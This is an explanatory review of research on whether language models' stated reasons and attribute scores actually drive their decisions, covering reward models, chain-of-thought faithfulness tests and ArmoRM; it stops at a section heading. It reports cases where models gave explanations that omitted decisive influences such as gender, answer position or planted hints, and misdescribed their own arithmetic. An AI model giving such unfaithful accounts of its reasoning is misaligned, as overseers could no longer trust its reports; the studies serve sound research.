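# Faithfulness of explicit attribute-based reasoning in language model decisions

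## What are attribute-based decisions, and when are their stated reasons faithful?

In an attribute-based decision, a language model rates each option on named properties, such as care, safety or correctness, and a further step turns the ratings into a choice. More commonly, systems use a single learned score for each option. Developers often present attribute-based systems as easier to inspect because a person can read the ratings and any reasons given with them. Researchers call those ratings and reasons faithful if they actually produced the decision, which is a separate question from whether a person can read them.

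### One choice, decided in two ways

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she may let a dying patient's son onto the ward after visiting hours. Answer A advises her to let him in and tell her supervisor afterwards. Answer B advises her to call the supervisor and keep the son outside until she has permission.

A scalar reward model is a model that learns from people's preferences to give each response one number. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the developer then trains a chatbot to write responses that earn high scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the most popular way of building such a model, which rests on a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley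 and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

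Training on preference pairs adjusts the model so that the response people chose tends to score higher than the one they rejected. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and about 1.17 if the annotator chose B, and the larger penalty goes with a stronger push to raise B's score relative to A's. The label records only which answer won, so an annotator who liked A for its kindness and another who liked it for its brevity supply the same training signal. Some datasets begin with finer ratings, but converting them to pairs discards that detail. Wang and colleagues point out that a pair rated 1 against 5 then carries the same label as a pair rated 2 against 3.

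That loss makes biases in the reward harder to notice. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward where 40% comes from a response's helpfulness and 60% from its length. Anyone who saw this split would suspect a bias towards long answers, but a scalar reward model outputs only the total.

The attribute-based route keeps the parts separate. An attribute is a named property on which someone compares the options, and an attribute score is the number an option receives on it. An aggregation rule turns the scores into a decision. A simple rule is a weighted sum, in which each attribute weight sets how much a difference on that attribute counts. With invented scores for the nurse's question:

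| | Care | Respect for authority | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Answer A wins when care has the heavier weight, but B wins when the weights are equal, even though the scores are the same. Two people who disagree about the outcome can therefore find out whether they disagree about how caring answer A is or about how much care should count. They couldn't do this with a scalar reward.

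In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model score answers to moral questions on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Target scores on the same attributes represent a user's values, and a distance calculation selects the answer whose scores are closest to the targets. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) use the broader term "commensurating function" for any function that combines separately measured objectives into one number. Whoever chooses the function also decides how much of one value to give up for another.

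### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the decision. An explanation can therefore be convincing without being accurate. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

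Readers' ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because readers can't see how the model reasoned. If they could, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

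Attribute scores need to be tested for faithfulness even though they are designed to show the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their precedent is attention, the component of a language model that weights some words of the input above others. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates a process and so loses information, which means a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task.

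### Why agreement between reason and decision is weak evidence

Suppose the chatbot writes that care matters most in the nurse's case, that answer A shows more care, and that it therefore picks A. The reason fits the choice, but the model could have arrived at the same text in two ways. It may have compared the answers on care and chosen A because of that comparison. Or something else about the question, perhaps only that A came first, may have led it to choose A, and it then wrote a reason to match.

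The order of writing doesn't show whether stated reasons are faithful either. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the answer may have been inevitable before the model wrote any reasoning. Agreement between the reasoning and the answer doesn't show faithfulness either. According to *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a model can write sensible reasoning and still get its answer directly from the question.

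A counterfactual edit, which is a controlled change to the input or to the written reasoning, can separate the two histories. A researcher might leave the nurse's question alone, swap the care scores so that B has 0.9 and A has 0.5, and ask the model to decide again. If it still picks A on grounds of care, the written comparison probably didn't affect the decision. If it switches to B, the scores had some influence, though other factors may have too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar logical test in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, in which a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged.

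### Four links that can fail separately

Four links connect an attribute's name to a trustworthy account of a decision, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. The failures attributed here to the nurse's chatbot are invented.

The link from score to attribute holds when a number labelled "care" measures care. It would fail if answer A scored 0.9 because it opened with two sentences of sympathy, while the same advice in one blunt line scored 0.5. Wang and colleagues report a similar problem in a reward model they built with 19 separate objectives. Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so they added a correction to remove the overlap.

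Even when the scores are good, the decision may not follow from them. For example, the chatbot could rate B higher on both care and authority and then recommend A. This cannot happen in a system like that of Adams and colleagues, short of a programming error, because ordinary arithmetic computes the choice from the scores. It can happen when a language model reads its own scores and then decides. Somov and colleagues found that models often fail to update their decisions after someone edits the rubric or checklist the models wrote.

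A model's report of its own priorities may not match the weights it actually gave them. For example, the chatbot might say afterwards that it gave care and authority equal weight, even though it almost always sided with the more caring answer across two hundred similar cases. In a real case described by Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup.

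The last link is between the influences an explanation mentions and those it leaves out. The chatbot might explain every choice by care and authority, yet reverse its choice whenever someone lists the two answers in the opposite order. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

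Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any explanation in words has to compress a computation spread across a large network, so a missing factor may show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it is false. That seems right for minor factors, but it is less reassuring in the hiring example, where the missing factor decided the outcome. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, holding that a faithful explanation may omit most of the internal computation but must include the causally important parts.

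The second link can hold when the first fails, as when a system adds up its scores correctly but every score measures length. An unmentioned influence can also enter through the scores. If the same answer scored higher for care when the nurse had a woman's name, a correct weighted sum would carry that bias into the decision. Written reasoning can also affect a decision without the model disclosing it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed several models' answers by inserting text into their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in long chains of thought, disclosed the influence in 35.3% of cases when the inserted text was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme.

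### How the worry arose

Researchers first raised this concern about free-form reasoning, before anyone applied it to attribute scores. Asking a model to think step by step often improves its answers, and many researchers assumed the steps showed how the model worked. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested that assumption by adding a bias to the prompt. In one version, as Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and when it was wrong they gave detailed arguments for it. Their explanations never mentioned the position of the options, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

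These prompts were built to mislead. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues used ordinary questions and edited the reasoning text instead of the prompt. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short at each sentence, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots, and then checked the answer. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of those science sets, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so the steps it wrote added little to its accuracy.

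Some of the results were reassuring. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the extra text just gives the model time for hidden computation. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which counts against the idea that the phrasing carries hidden information. The results on model size were less reassuring. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer without the reasoning and so relies on it less. They could not independently observe the model's internal process, though, and they present each test as ruling out only one kind of unfaithfulness.

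By 2025 developers were training reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested whether these chains disclose what influenced the answer. They put hints to the answer into exam-style questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the model's choice. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adds that the unfaithful chains of thought in the same study were longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omissions.

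Rates like those two vary with the model, the kind of cue and the method of counting. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues more often than models without reasoning training, with large differences between kinds of cue. Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models and found that they acknowledged decisive hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

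The older assumption has persisted after much of this evidence appeared. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it classified 217 of them as basing a central claim on treating a model's reasoning text as an account of what that model was doing.

Later research has moved towards structured reasons and decisions that involve several attributes. Free text is hard to test because, as Somov and colleagues note, much of it is redundant or stylistic, and a researcher cannot easily tell which sentence should matter. A rubric whose items add up to a grade is easier to test, because changing one item determines what the new grade should be. For decisions with several attributes, Matton and colleagues change one feature of a question at a time, measure how far the model's answers shift, and compare that effect with how often its explanations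 give the feature as a reason.

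## How does a model decide by scoring named attributes?

People disagree about what makes a good answer, and Adams and colleagues designed their attribute-scoring system with that disagreement in mind. A scalar reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns something close to the average preference. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats the differences between people as noise. Their alternative is steerable pluralism, in which a user names an attribute, such as a value or a school of thought, and the model gives an answer consistent with it. They also suggest that such models may be easier to interpret because the link between a decision and its source would be clearer.

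Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "faithful" when it fits the attribute the user asked for. An answer can be faithful in this sense even if the reasons given with it don't reflect how the model reached it.

In Adams and colleagues' system, the language model only scores the options. It is never given the user's target, which specifies a desired level between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

### From a question to a set of scores

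The method is called few-shot comparative regression. The prompt contains a few solved examples (few-shot), and the model scores all the options together (comparative) by predicting numbers (regression).

Each prompt covers one attribute. The prompt for care defines it as protecting others from harm and promoting well-being through kindness. The model gives each response a score from 0 to 100, where 0 is a strong lack of care, 50 is neutral and 100 is a perfect demonstration of care. The prompt also includes five solved examples as a rough guide to scoring. The system picks them from training set questions similar to the new one and makes sure that together they show every level of the scale.

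The model then receives the new question, which in one of the paper's examples is whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn all your bridges. A constraint on the output format makes the model write a sentence of reasoning and then a score for each response. In this example, the amicable answer gets 83 for care and the bridge-burning answer gets 0.

The system repeats this for every attribute in the target, so six attributes need six prompts. In the more accurate version, it also runs each prompt five times, with some randomness in the model's output, and averages the scores. It then rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

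### What a reader can check and correct

The code picks the response whose scores lie closest to the target in Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. With care and authority as the only attributes, and a target of 1.0 for care and 0.0 for authority, the distance is:

distance = √((care score − 1.0)² + (authority score − 0.0)²)

Suppose the model scores response A 0.83 for care and 0.67 for authority, and response B 0.50 for care and 0.17 for authority. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows shows what happens after a single change. All the scores are invented.

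| | Distance of A | Distance of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 0.69 | 0.53 | B |
| A's authority score corrected to 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.53 | A |
| Authority left out of the target | 0.17 | 0.50 | A |
| Squared gap on care counted four times | 0.75 | 1.01 | A |

Response A is the more caring of the two, but it loses because its authority score of 0.67 is too high. A reader who thinks that score is a mistake can replace it with 0.17 and see the choice change without running the model again. The reader can also work out that A wins whenever its authority score is below 0.50, so changing the score to 0.60 would not change the choice.

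The last two rows concern the user's side of the calculation. The distance rule counts every attribute in the target equally, and Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. Someone who cares far more about kindness than authority would therefore get B here, though they probably wanted A.

A target of 0.0 also means that the user wants a low score, not that the attribute doesn't matter. The prompt describes a response that scores low on authority as one that demonstrates subversion, so a user who sets authority to 0.0 is asking for rebellious answers. A user who doesn't care about authority either way would need to leave it out. Another difference from a weighted sum is that a response can score too high on an attribute. If the target for care is 0.5, a response that scores 0.5 beats one that scores 0.9.

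### Putting the target in the prompt

A simpler way to steer a model is to describe the target in words and ask it to choose. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tried this on medical triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat and how. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. They labelled the choices in each scenario as high or low on the relevant attribute.

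The prompt defined the attribute, described what a high or low level of it looks like, and asked for reasoning and a choice. When the prompt set no target, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from Meta, picked the high choice 49.4% of the time. It picked the high choice 79.6% of the time when asked for it, and the low choice 76.1% of the time when asked for that instead.

The prompt usually moved the choice in the right direction, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the choice follows from the attribute, and there are no scores to check. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced helper has six casualties. Hu and colleagues told the model to be highly risk-averse, and it chose to have the medic treat three patients and leave three to the helper, which matched the label. Its main reason was that treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate. They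 define risk aversion as a preference for a narrower range of outcomes, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. A medic who cared only about saving the most people could have given the same reason, so the explanation doesn't show that risk aversion affected the choice.

Their best results came from a voting scheme. The model answered five times under the prompt for the target and five times under the opposite prompt, and the second set counted as votes against. This raised accuracy to 83.0% for high targets and 86.4% for low ones. Five answers under the target prompt alone did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the votes against. However, the explanation given for the decision is the reasoning from one randomly chosen answer that supported the winning side, so it can't include the votes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations written by language models come with caveats,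 and cite Lanham and colleagues on the point.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a later tool that shows prompted and unprompted decisions side by side. In one example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When prompted for high moral desert, it chooses the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

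*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against reading too much into such changes. A model that responds to a condition is steerable, but only agreement with independent human evidence shows that it moved towards the right target. Ravichandran and colleagues compared models with human labels and survey answers, and the results were mixed. On the triage scenarios, prompting raised the accuracy of four models from about 50% to between 65.7% and 75.3%. A model that ignores the target would score 50%, because each scenario has a high and a low target and the same answer is right for only one of them. On public opinion surveys, where the targets were demographic groups, prompting sometimes reduced accuracy. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told that respondents earned $100,000 or more, its accuracy in predicting their answers fell from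 70.0% to 56.4%.

A moderate level of an attribute is also hard to specify in words. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, used the voting scheme of Hu and colleagues with GPT-4 and GPT-5 to choose insurance plans for three imaginary customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Both models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers and clearly worse for the moderate one. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also describe the extremes.

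They also tested an older kind of system, which estimates a risk tolerance for each plan from similar past cases and picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the target. This one-attribute distance rule did better for the moderate customer, but overall accuracy was about 0.89 for all three systems, so the advantage was limited to that customer.

### How often each method picks the right response

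Adams and colleagues compared the two approaches on two human-labeled datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains chatbot answers to moral questions from an internet forum. Three annotators had linked each answer to moral rules of thumb, recorded which of the six moral attributes, from care to sanctity, the rules involved, and said whether the answer agreed with the rules. Adams and colleagues counted each agreement as +1 and each disagreement as −1, added up the three annotations and rescaled the total to a 0–1 scale. HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, which people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The test sets had 336 questions from the first dataset and 500 from the second.

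They define the correct response as the one whose human labels are closest to the target. They drew 60 targets at random for the moral dataset and 50 for HelpSteer2, some with a single attribute and some with all of them. The table gives the average accuracy across those targets for the version that samples the model five times.

| Dataset | Llama model size | Target in the prompt | Scores and distance rule |
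|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 3 billion | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Choosing at random between the two HelpSteer2 responses would give 50%, and the prompted 3-billion-parameter model did barely better. Scoring did better than prompting in every row, and on HelpSteer2 the gap was wider for the larger model. On the moral dataset the gap was only three or four points, and using a model more than twenty times the size improved scoring by less than one point. Adams and colleagues call their differences statistically significant because they averaged over so many targets. But all the targets share the same few hundred questions, so I trust the gap on the moral dataset less than the gap on HelpSteer2.

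The remaining errors all come from the model's scores. The correct response is the one the distance rule selects when applied to the human labels, so a model whose scores matched the labels would be right every time. The 3-billion-parameter model picks the wrong HelpSteer2 response 41% of the time because its scores differ from the labels, even though the arithmetic is correct.

Adams and colleagues also checked whether the solved examples alone explained the scoring method's advantage. They gave the prompted method five similar questions with the correct choices filled in, and its accuracy hardly changed. The number of attributes mattered more, because with all five HelpSteer2 attributes in the target, the prompted method's accuracy fell to chance while the scoring method's stayed above it.

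One baseline was a scalar reward model, which picked the response with the higher reward. Averaged over targets, it did about as well as random choice, as expected, because it can't take a target into account. On HelpSteer2, it matched a target with every attribute at 1 far more often than a target with every attribute at 0. The prompted method also had trouble with the all-0 target, which suggests that the model's general preference for "good" answers was overriding its instructions.

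The scoring method was about equally accurate at both extremes, and Adams and colleagues take this as evidence that the distance rule reduces the effect of the model's bias. The rule itself produces part of that balance, though. With two responses and one attribute, the code picks the higher score for a high target and the lower score for a low one, so both choices are right if the model has ranked the responses correctly and wrong otherwise. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the scores are free of bias.

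The method is slow. With the 3-billion-parameter model and five samples, it took about 380 seconds per HelpSteer2 question on one graphics processor, compared with 13 seconds for the prompted method and 0.2 seconds for the reward model. But the scores don't depend on the target, so the system can store and reuse them for any number of users, while the prompted method has to start again for each user.

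The same team applied the method to battlefield triage in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025). They report an average improvement of 31% in alignment score over a model that ignores the target. That score compares the target with the average attribute value of all the choices, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The distance rule follows a bad target as exactly as a good one. In one of the paper's examples, the target for in-group bias is 90 out of 100, and the system treats the soldier from the medic's own unit before the enemy.

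### The sentences that come with the scores

Anyone who has the scores and the target can recompute the choice. The model also writes a sentence of reasoning before each score, but the design does not guarantee that these sentences explain the scores, and Adams and colleagues did not test whether they do. The model writes each sentence while scoring a single attribute and without knowing the target, so a sentence can explain at most one score. Adams and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the sentences as explaining why the system chose one response over another for a given target.

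The solved examples give some reason to doubt even that. For HelpSteer2, the researchers made the example sentences by giving a language model the human rating and having it complete a phrase such as "The response is very helpful because", so each example justifies a score that was already fixed. For the moral dataset, they filled a template with the annotators' rules of thumb. A new question comes with no such rules, so the model has to supply its own, and it may pick one that fits a score it would have given anyway.

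A researcher could test this with a counterfactual edit, changing "agrees with the care rule of thumb" to "disagrees" and checking whether a score of 83 drops. Averaging over five samples complicates the test, since the final score then has five accompanying sentences and may match none of the five original scores. Adams and colleagues propose that people vet the example sentences in future work, but that would mainly make the sentences more plausible.

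*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) evaluates faithfulness in steerable models that reason in prose. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards steered these models best. This training method rewards a model for reaching a known correct answer, but does not directly reward it for describing its reasoning accurately.

### Where newer systems put the arithmetic

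Some systems from 2026 use exact arithmetic at a different point. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses it to select the values that should guide a response. A language model rates the relevance of each of 19 basic human values to the user's question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's questionnaire score for that value, measured relative to the user's average, and steers the response towards the values with the highest products.

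Suppose a question is fully relevant to tradition and half relevant to benevolence, and the user scores −0.6 on tradition and +0.8 on benevolence. The products are −0.6 and +0.4, so benevolence comes first. A reader can check that step, but can't tell from the arithmetic whether benevolence shaped the response the model then writes. By contrast, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a judge whose final step is exact because it adds up separate ratings of how decisive each attribute is, each with a plus or minus sign for the option the attribute favours.

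Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then have it condense the reasons into a small set of named attributes. They start without a list of attributes or a target. For moral dilemmas, the attributes included moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The system then learns from a person's choices how much weight they give each attribute. It can also show its guesses in plain language after each choice, so the person can confirm, remove or change them.

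They tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, with 20 choices each. The named attributes predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions in the model's numerical representation of the options, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named attributes also did at least as well as the unnamed directions that capture the most variation between options, so using readable attributes did not reduce accuracy in these two domains.

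Corrections from users had less consistent effects. When people could confirm or remove the system's guesses, accuracy on dilemmas rose by a further 4.5 points. On films, the same kind of feedback did not improve accuracy (the estimated change was −0.7 points), but participants preferred the profiles built with it and rated the predictions from those profiles as more accurate.

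## Does splitting a learned reward into attributes make it readable?

Adams and colleagues get their attribute scores by prompting a language model once per attribute, which can take minutes per question. A reward model trained to predict such scores can produce them all in a single pass. Wang and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with ArmoRM, the model with 19 objectives whose scores tracked verbosity. Later attempts at readable rewards often keep its basic design, in which each part of the reward has a score and the prompt determines that score's weight.

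### How ArmoRM adds up a reward

Wang and colleagues started from a scalar reward model based on Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They removed the final layer, which turned the network's internal features into one number, and put in a layer that gives 19 numbers, one for each attribute. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. For a prompt x and a response y, each attribute score is a weighted sum of the features f(x, y):

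scoreᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

They fitted wᵢ on eight datasets of rated responses by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

The next step corrects for length by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

correctedᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of rated responses.

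A gating network then sets the attribute weights. It is a small neural network that reads the features of the prompt, without the response, and gives 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum:

reward = Σ gᵢ(x) × correctedᵢ

Most of the scores shared a bias towards length, which a sum with non-negative weights could not have cancelled, so the scores are corrected before they are added. The gate learned its weights from ten datasets of pairwise preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues wanted it to give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a smaller one when someone needs help with maths.

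Suppose a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall. Answer A is long and thorough. Answer B is short and warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners. The gate gives weights of 0.5 to helpfulness, 0.3 to correctness, 0.2 to safety and zero to the other attributes. The values of λ for the first three are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A scores 0.9 for verbosity and B scores 0.4. All these numbers are invented.

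| | Weight | A, raw | B, raw | A, corrected | B, corrected | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Weighted total | | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

B wins by 0.08, and the last column divides that lead exactly among the attributes.

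### What the breakdown leaves out

The correctness row in the table is misleading. Both answers have a raw correctness score of 0.70, so B's advantage of 0.03 comes entirely from being shorter. Adding up the length penalties from all three rows gives verbosity a weight of −0.28, or −(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1). The answers differ by 0.5 in verbosity, so length gives B a 0.14 advantage, which turns A's raw lead of 0.06 into a lead of 0.08 for B. The decision would be easier to understand if the display listed length as a separate item, though the size of that item would change from prompt to prompt because it depends on the gate.

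The correction may also remove too much. It guarantees only that length and score are unrelated on average in one dataset, and it lowers a response's score for length whether the extra words are padding or a necessary warning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. It also argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to others.

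ArmoRM's weights come without an explanation. The gate learned the weights that best predicted the preferred response in each training pair, and nobody specified how much safety should matter for a question about mould. It computes the weights with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which a person can't read. Different weights might also produce nearly the same rewards. If the scores for honesty and truthfulness rise and fall together, a gate that puts 0.4 on honesty and nothing on truthfulness will behave almost the same as one that does the opposite, but a reader would infer different priorities from their weights.

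The names of the scores come from the rating data, and regression finds the combination of features that best predicts those ratings. An output called "honesty" could therefore measure something that only accompanies honesty in the eight datasets.

ArmoRM, which splits the reward into attributes, was more accurate overall than the scalar model that supplied its features. It scored 89.0 against 83.6 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. It was much better on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). But ArmoRM also had further training on rated responses and preference pairs, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from splitting the reward.

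### Teaching the attributes with fewer labels

Ratings on many attributes are expensive. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number needed. They use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that a person can understand and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. Their concepts are ten attributes, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights computed from the prompt.

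The labels are comparative. For one pair of responses and one attribute, a label records which response is better on that attribute. The model predicts an average and a variance for each score, so it also gives an estimate of its own uncertainty. After each round of training, the system chooses which labels to buy next by expected information gain, the amount that a label should reduce its uncertainty:

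gain = entropy(average prediction) − average(entropy of each prediction)

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction, and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that response B is the more honest and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain from a label is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label would help show which version is right. If both versions gave 50%, the gain would be zero because their predictions would be the same.

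Laguna and colleagues acquired 320 labels per round. Each label covers one attribute of one pair, and labeling a pair completely takes ten. Labeling even one pair for each training prompt (70% of UltraFeedback's 63,967) would take about 448,000 labels. Over five repetitions, choosing labels by expected information gain improved accuracy on the attributes faster than choosing them at random. Choosing the labels with the highest variance helped little, perhaps because the two responses in many uncertain pairs really are close. Accuracy on the overall preference was about the same for every method. Laguna and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the accuracies as numbers.

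The experiment is weaker evidence about human preferences than its design suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, produced the attribute labels, and the preference labels were a linear combination of them. Every preference in the data therefore depended on the ten attributes by construction, so the experiment can't show whether people's real preferences do.

Laguna and colleagues also warn about leakage, where information affects the decision in a way the named attributes don't reveal. They avoided one source by taking their features from Llama 2, which Meta released before UltraFeedback existed. When they switched to Llama-3 8B, which was probably trained on the dataset, the features already correlated strongly with the attributes, and acquiring labels brought little or no improvement. Leakage can also happen inside the bottleneck, because training rewards the model for predicting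 preferences as well as attributes. A score named "readability" could therefore come to carry other information that helps predict the preferred response.

### Why a large weight may explain nothing

In the mould example, helpfulness has the largest weight but contributes nothing to B's lead, because the two answers have the same corrected score for it. Anyone who explained the choice from the weights would wrongly conclude that it was mainly about helpfulness. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examine this mistake in reward models that learn their own parts.

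Their models are mixtures of experts, which here are small scoring units inside the reward model. A router weights the experts, like the gate in ArmoRM. Developers train the whole model on pairwise preferences, without attribute ratings, so the experts start out unnamed. Earlier work named each expert by collecting the prompts that gave it the highest routing weights and asking a language model what they had in common. But the router takes only the prompt as input, so its weights are the same for both responses. They can show that an expert handles cooking questions, but not what kind of answer it scores highly.

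The difference between an expert's scores for the two responses has the opposite problem. An expert may separate them sharply on a prompt where its weight is close to zero, and then its opinion hardly counts. Wang, Mu and colleagues multiply the two quantities to get the contribution contrast of expert k:

contrastₖ = weightₖ(x) × [scoreₖ(x, chosen) − scoreₖ(x, rejected)]

The sign of a contrast shows which response the expert supports, and its size shows how much the expert adds to the gap between the two responses. In the mould example, the contrasts are 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05, as shown in the last column of the table.

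To name an expert, they take the ten pairs with the largest contrasts and have a language model describe what the favoured responses share. They also adjust the training so that a few experts account for each decision, every expert gets used, and different experts contribute on different pairs. In the main experiments, they put 20 experts on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and use two preference datasets, one from Reddit and one called 700K.

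Contribution contrast produced names that describe answers as well as topics. Routing weights produced descriptions of people seeking baking advice or asking about fictional worlds. With contribution contrast, one Reddit expert was named "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", and another was described as answering cooking questions with links to authoritative sources. On 700K, though, three of the 20 experts received the same name, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", so a reader couldn't tell from the names what each of them added.

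### How well the named parts explain decisions

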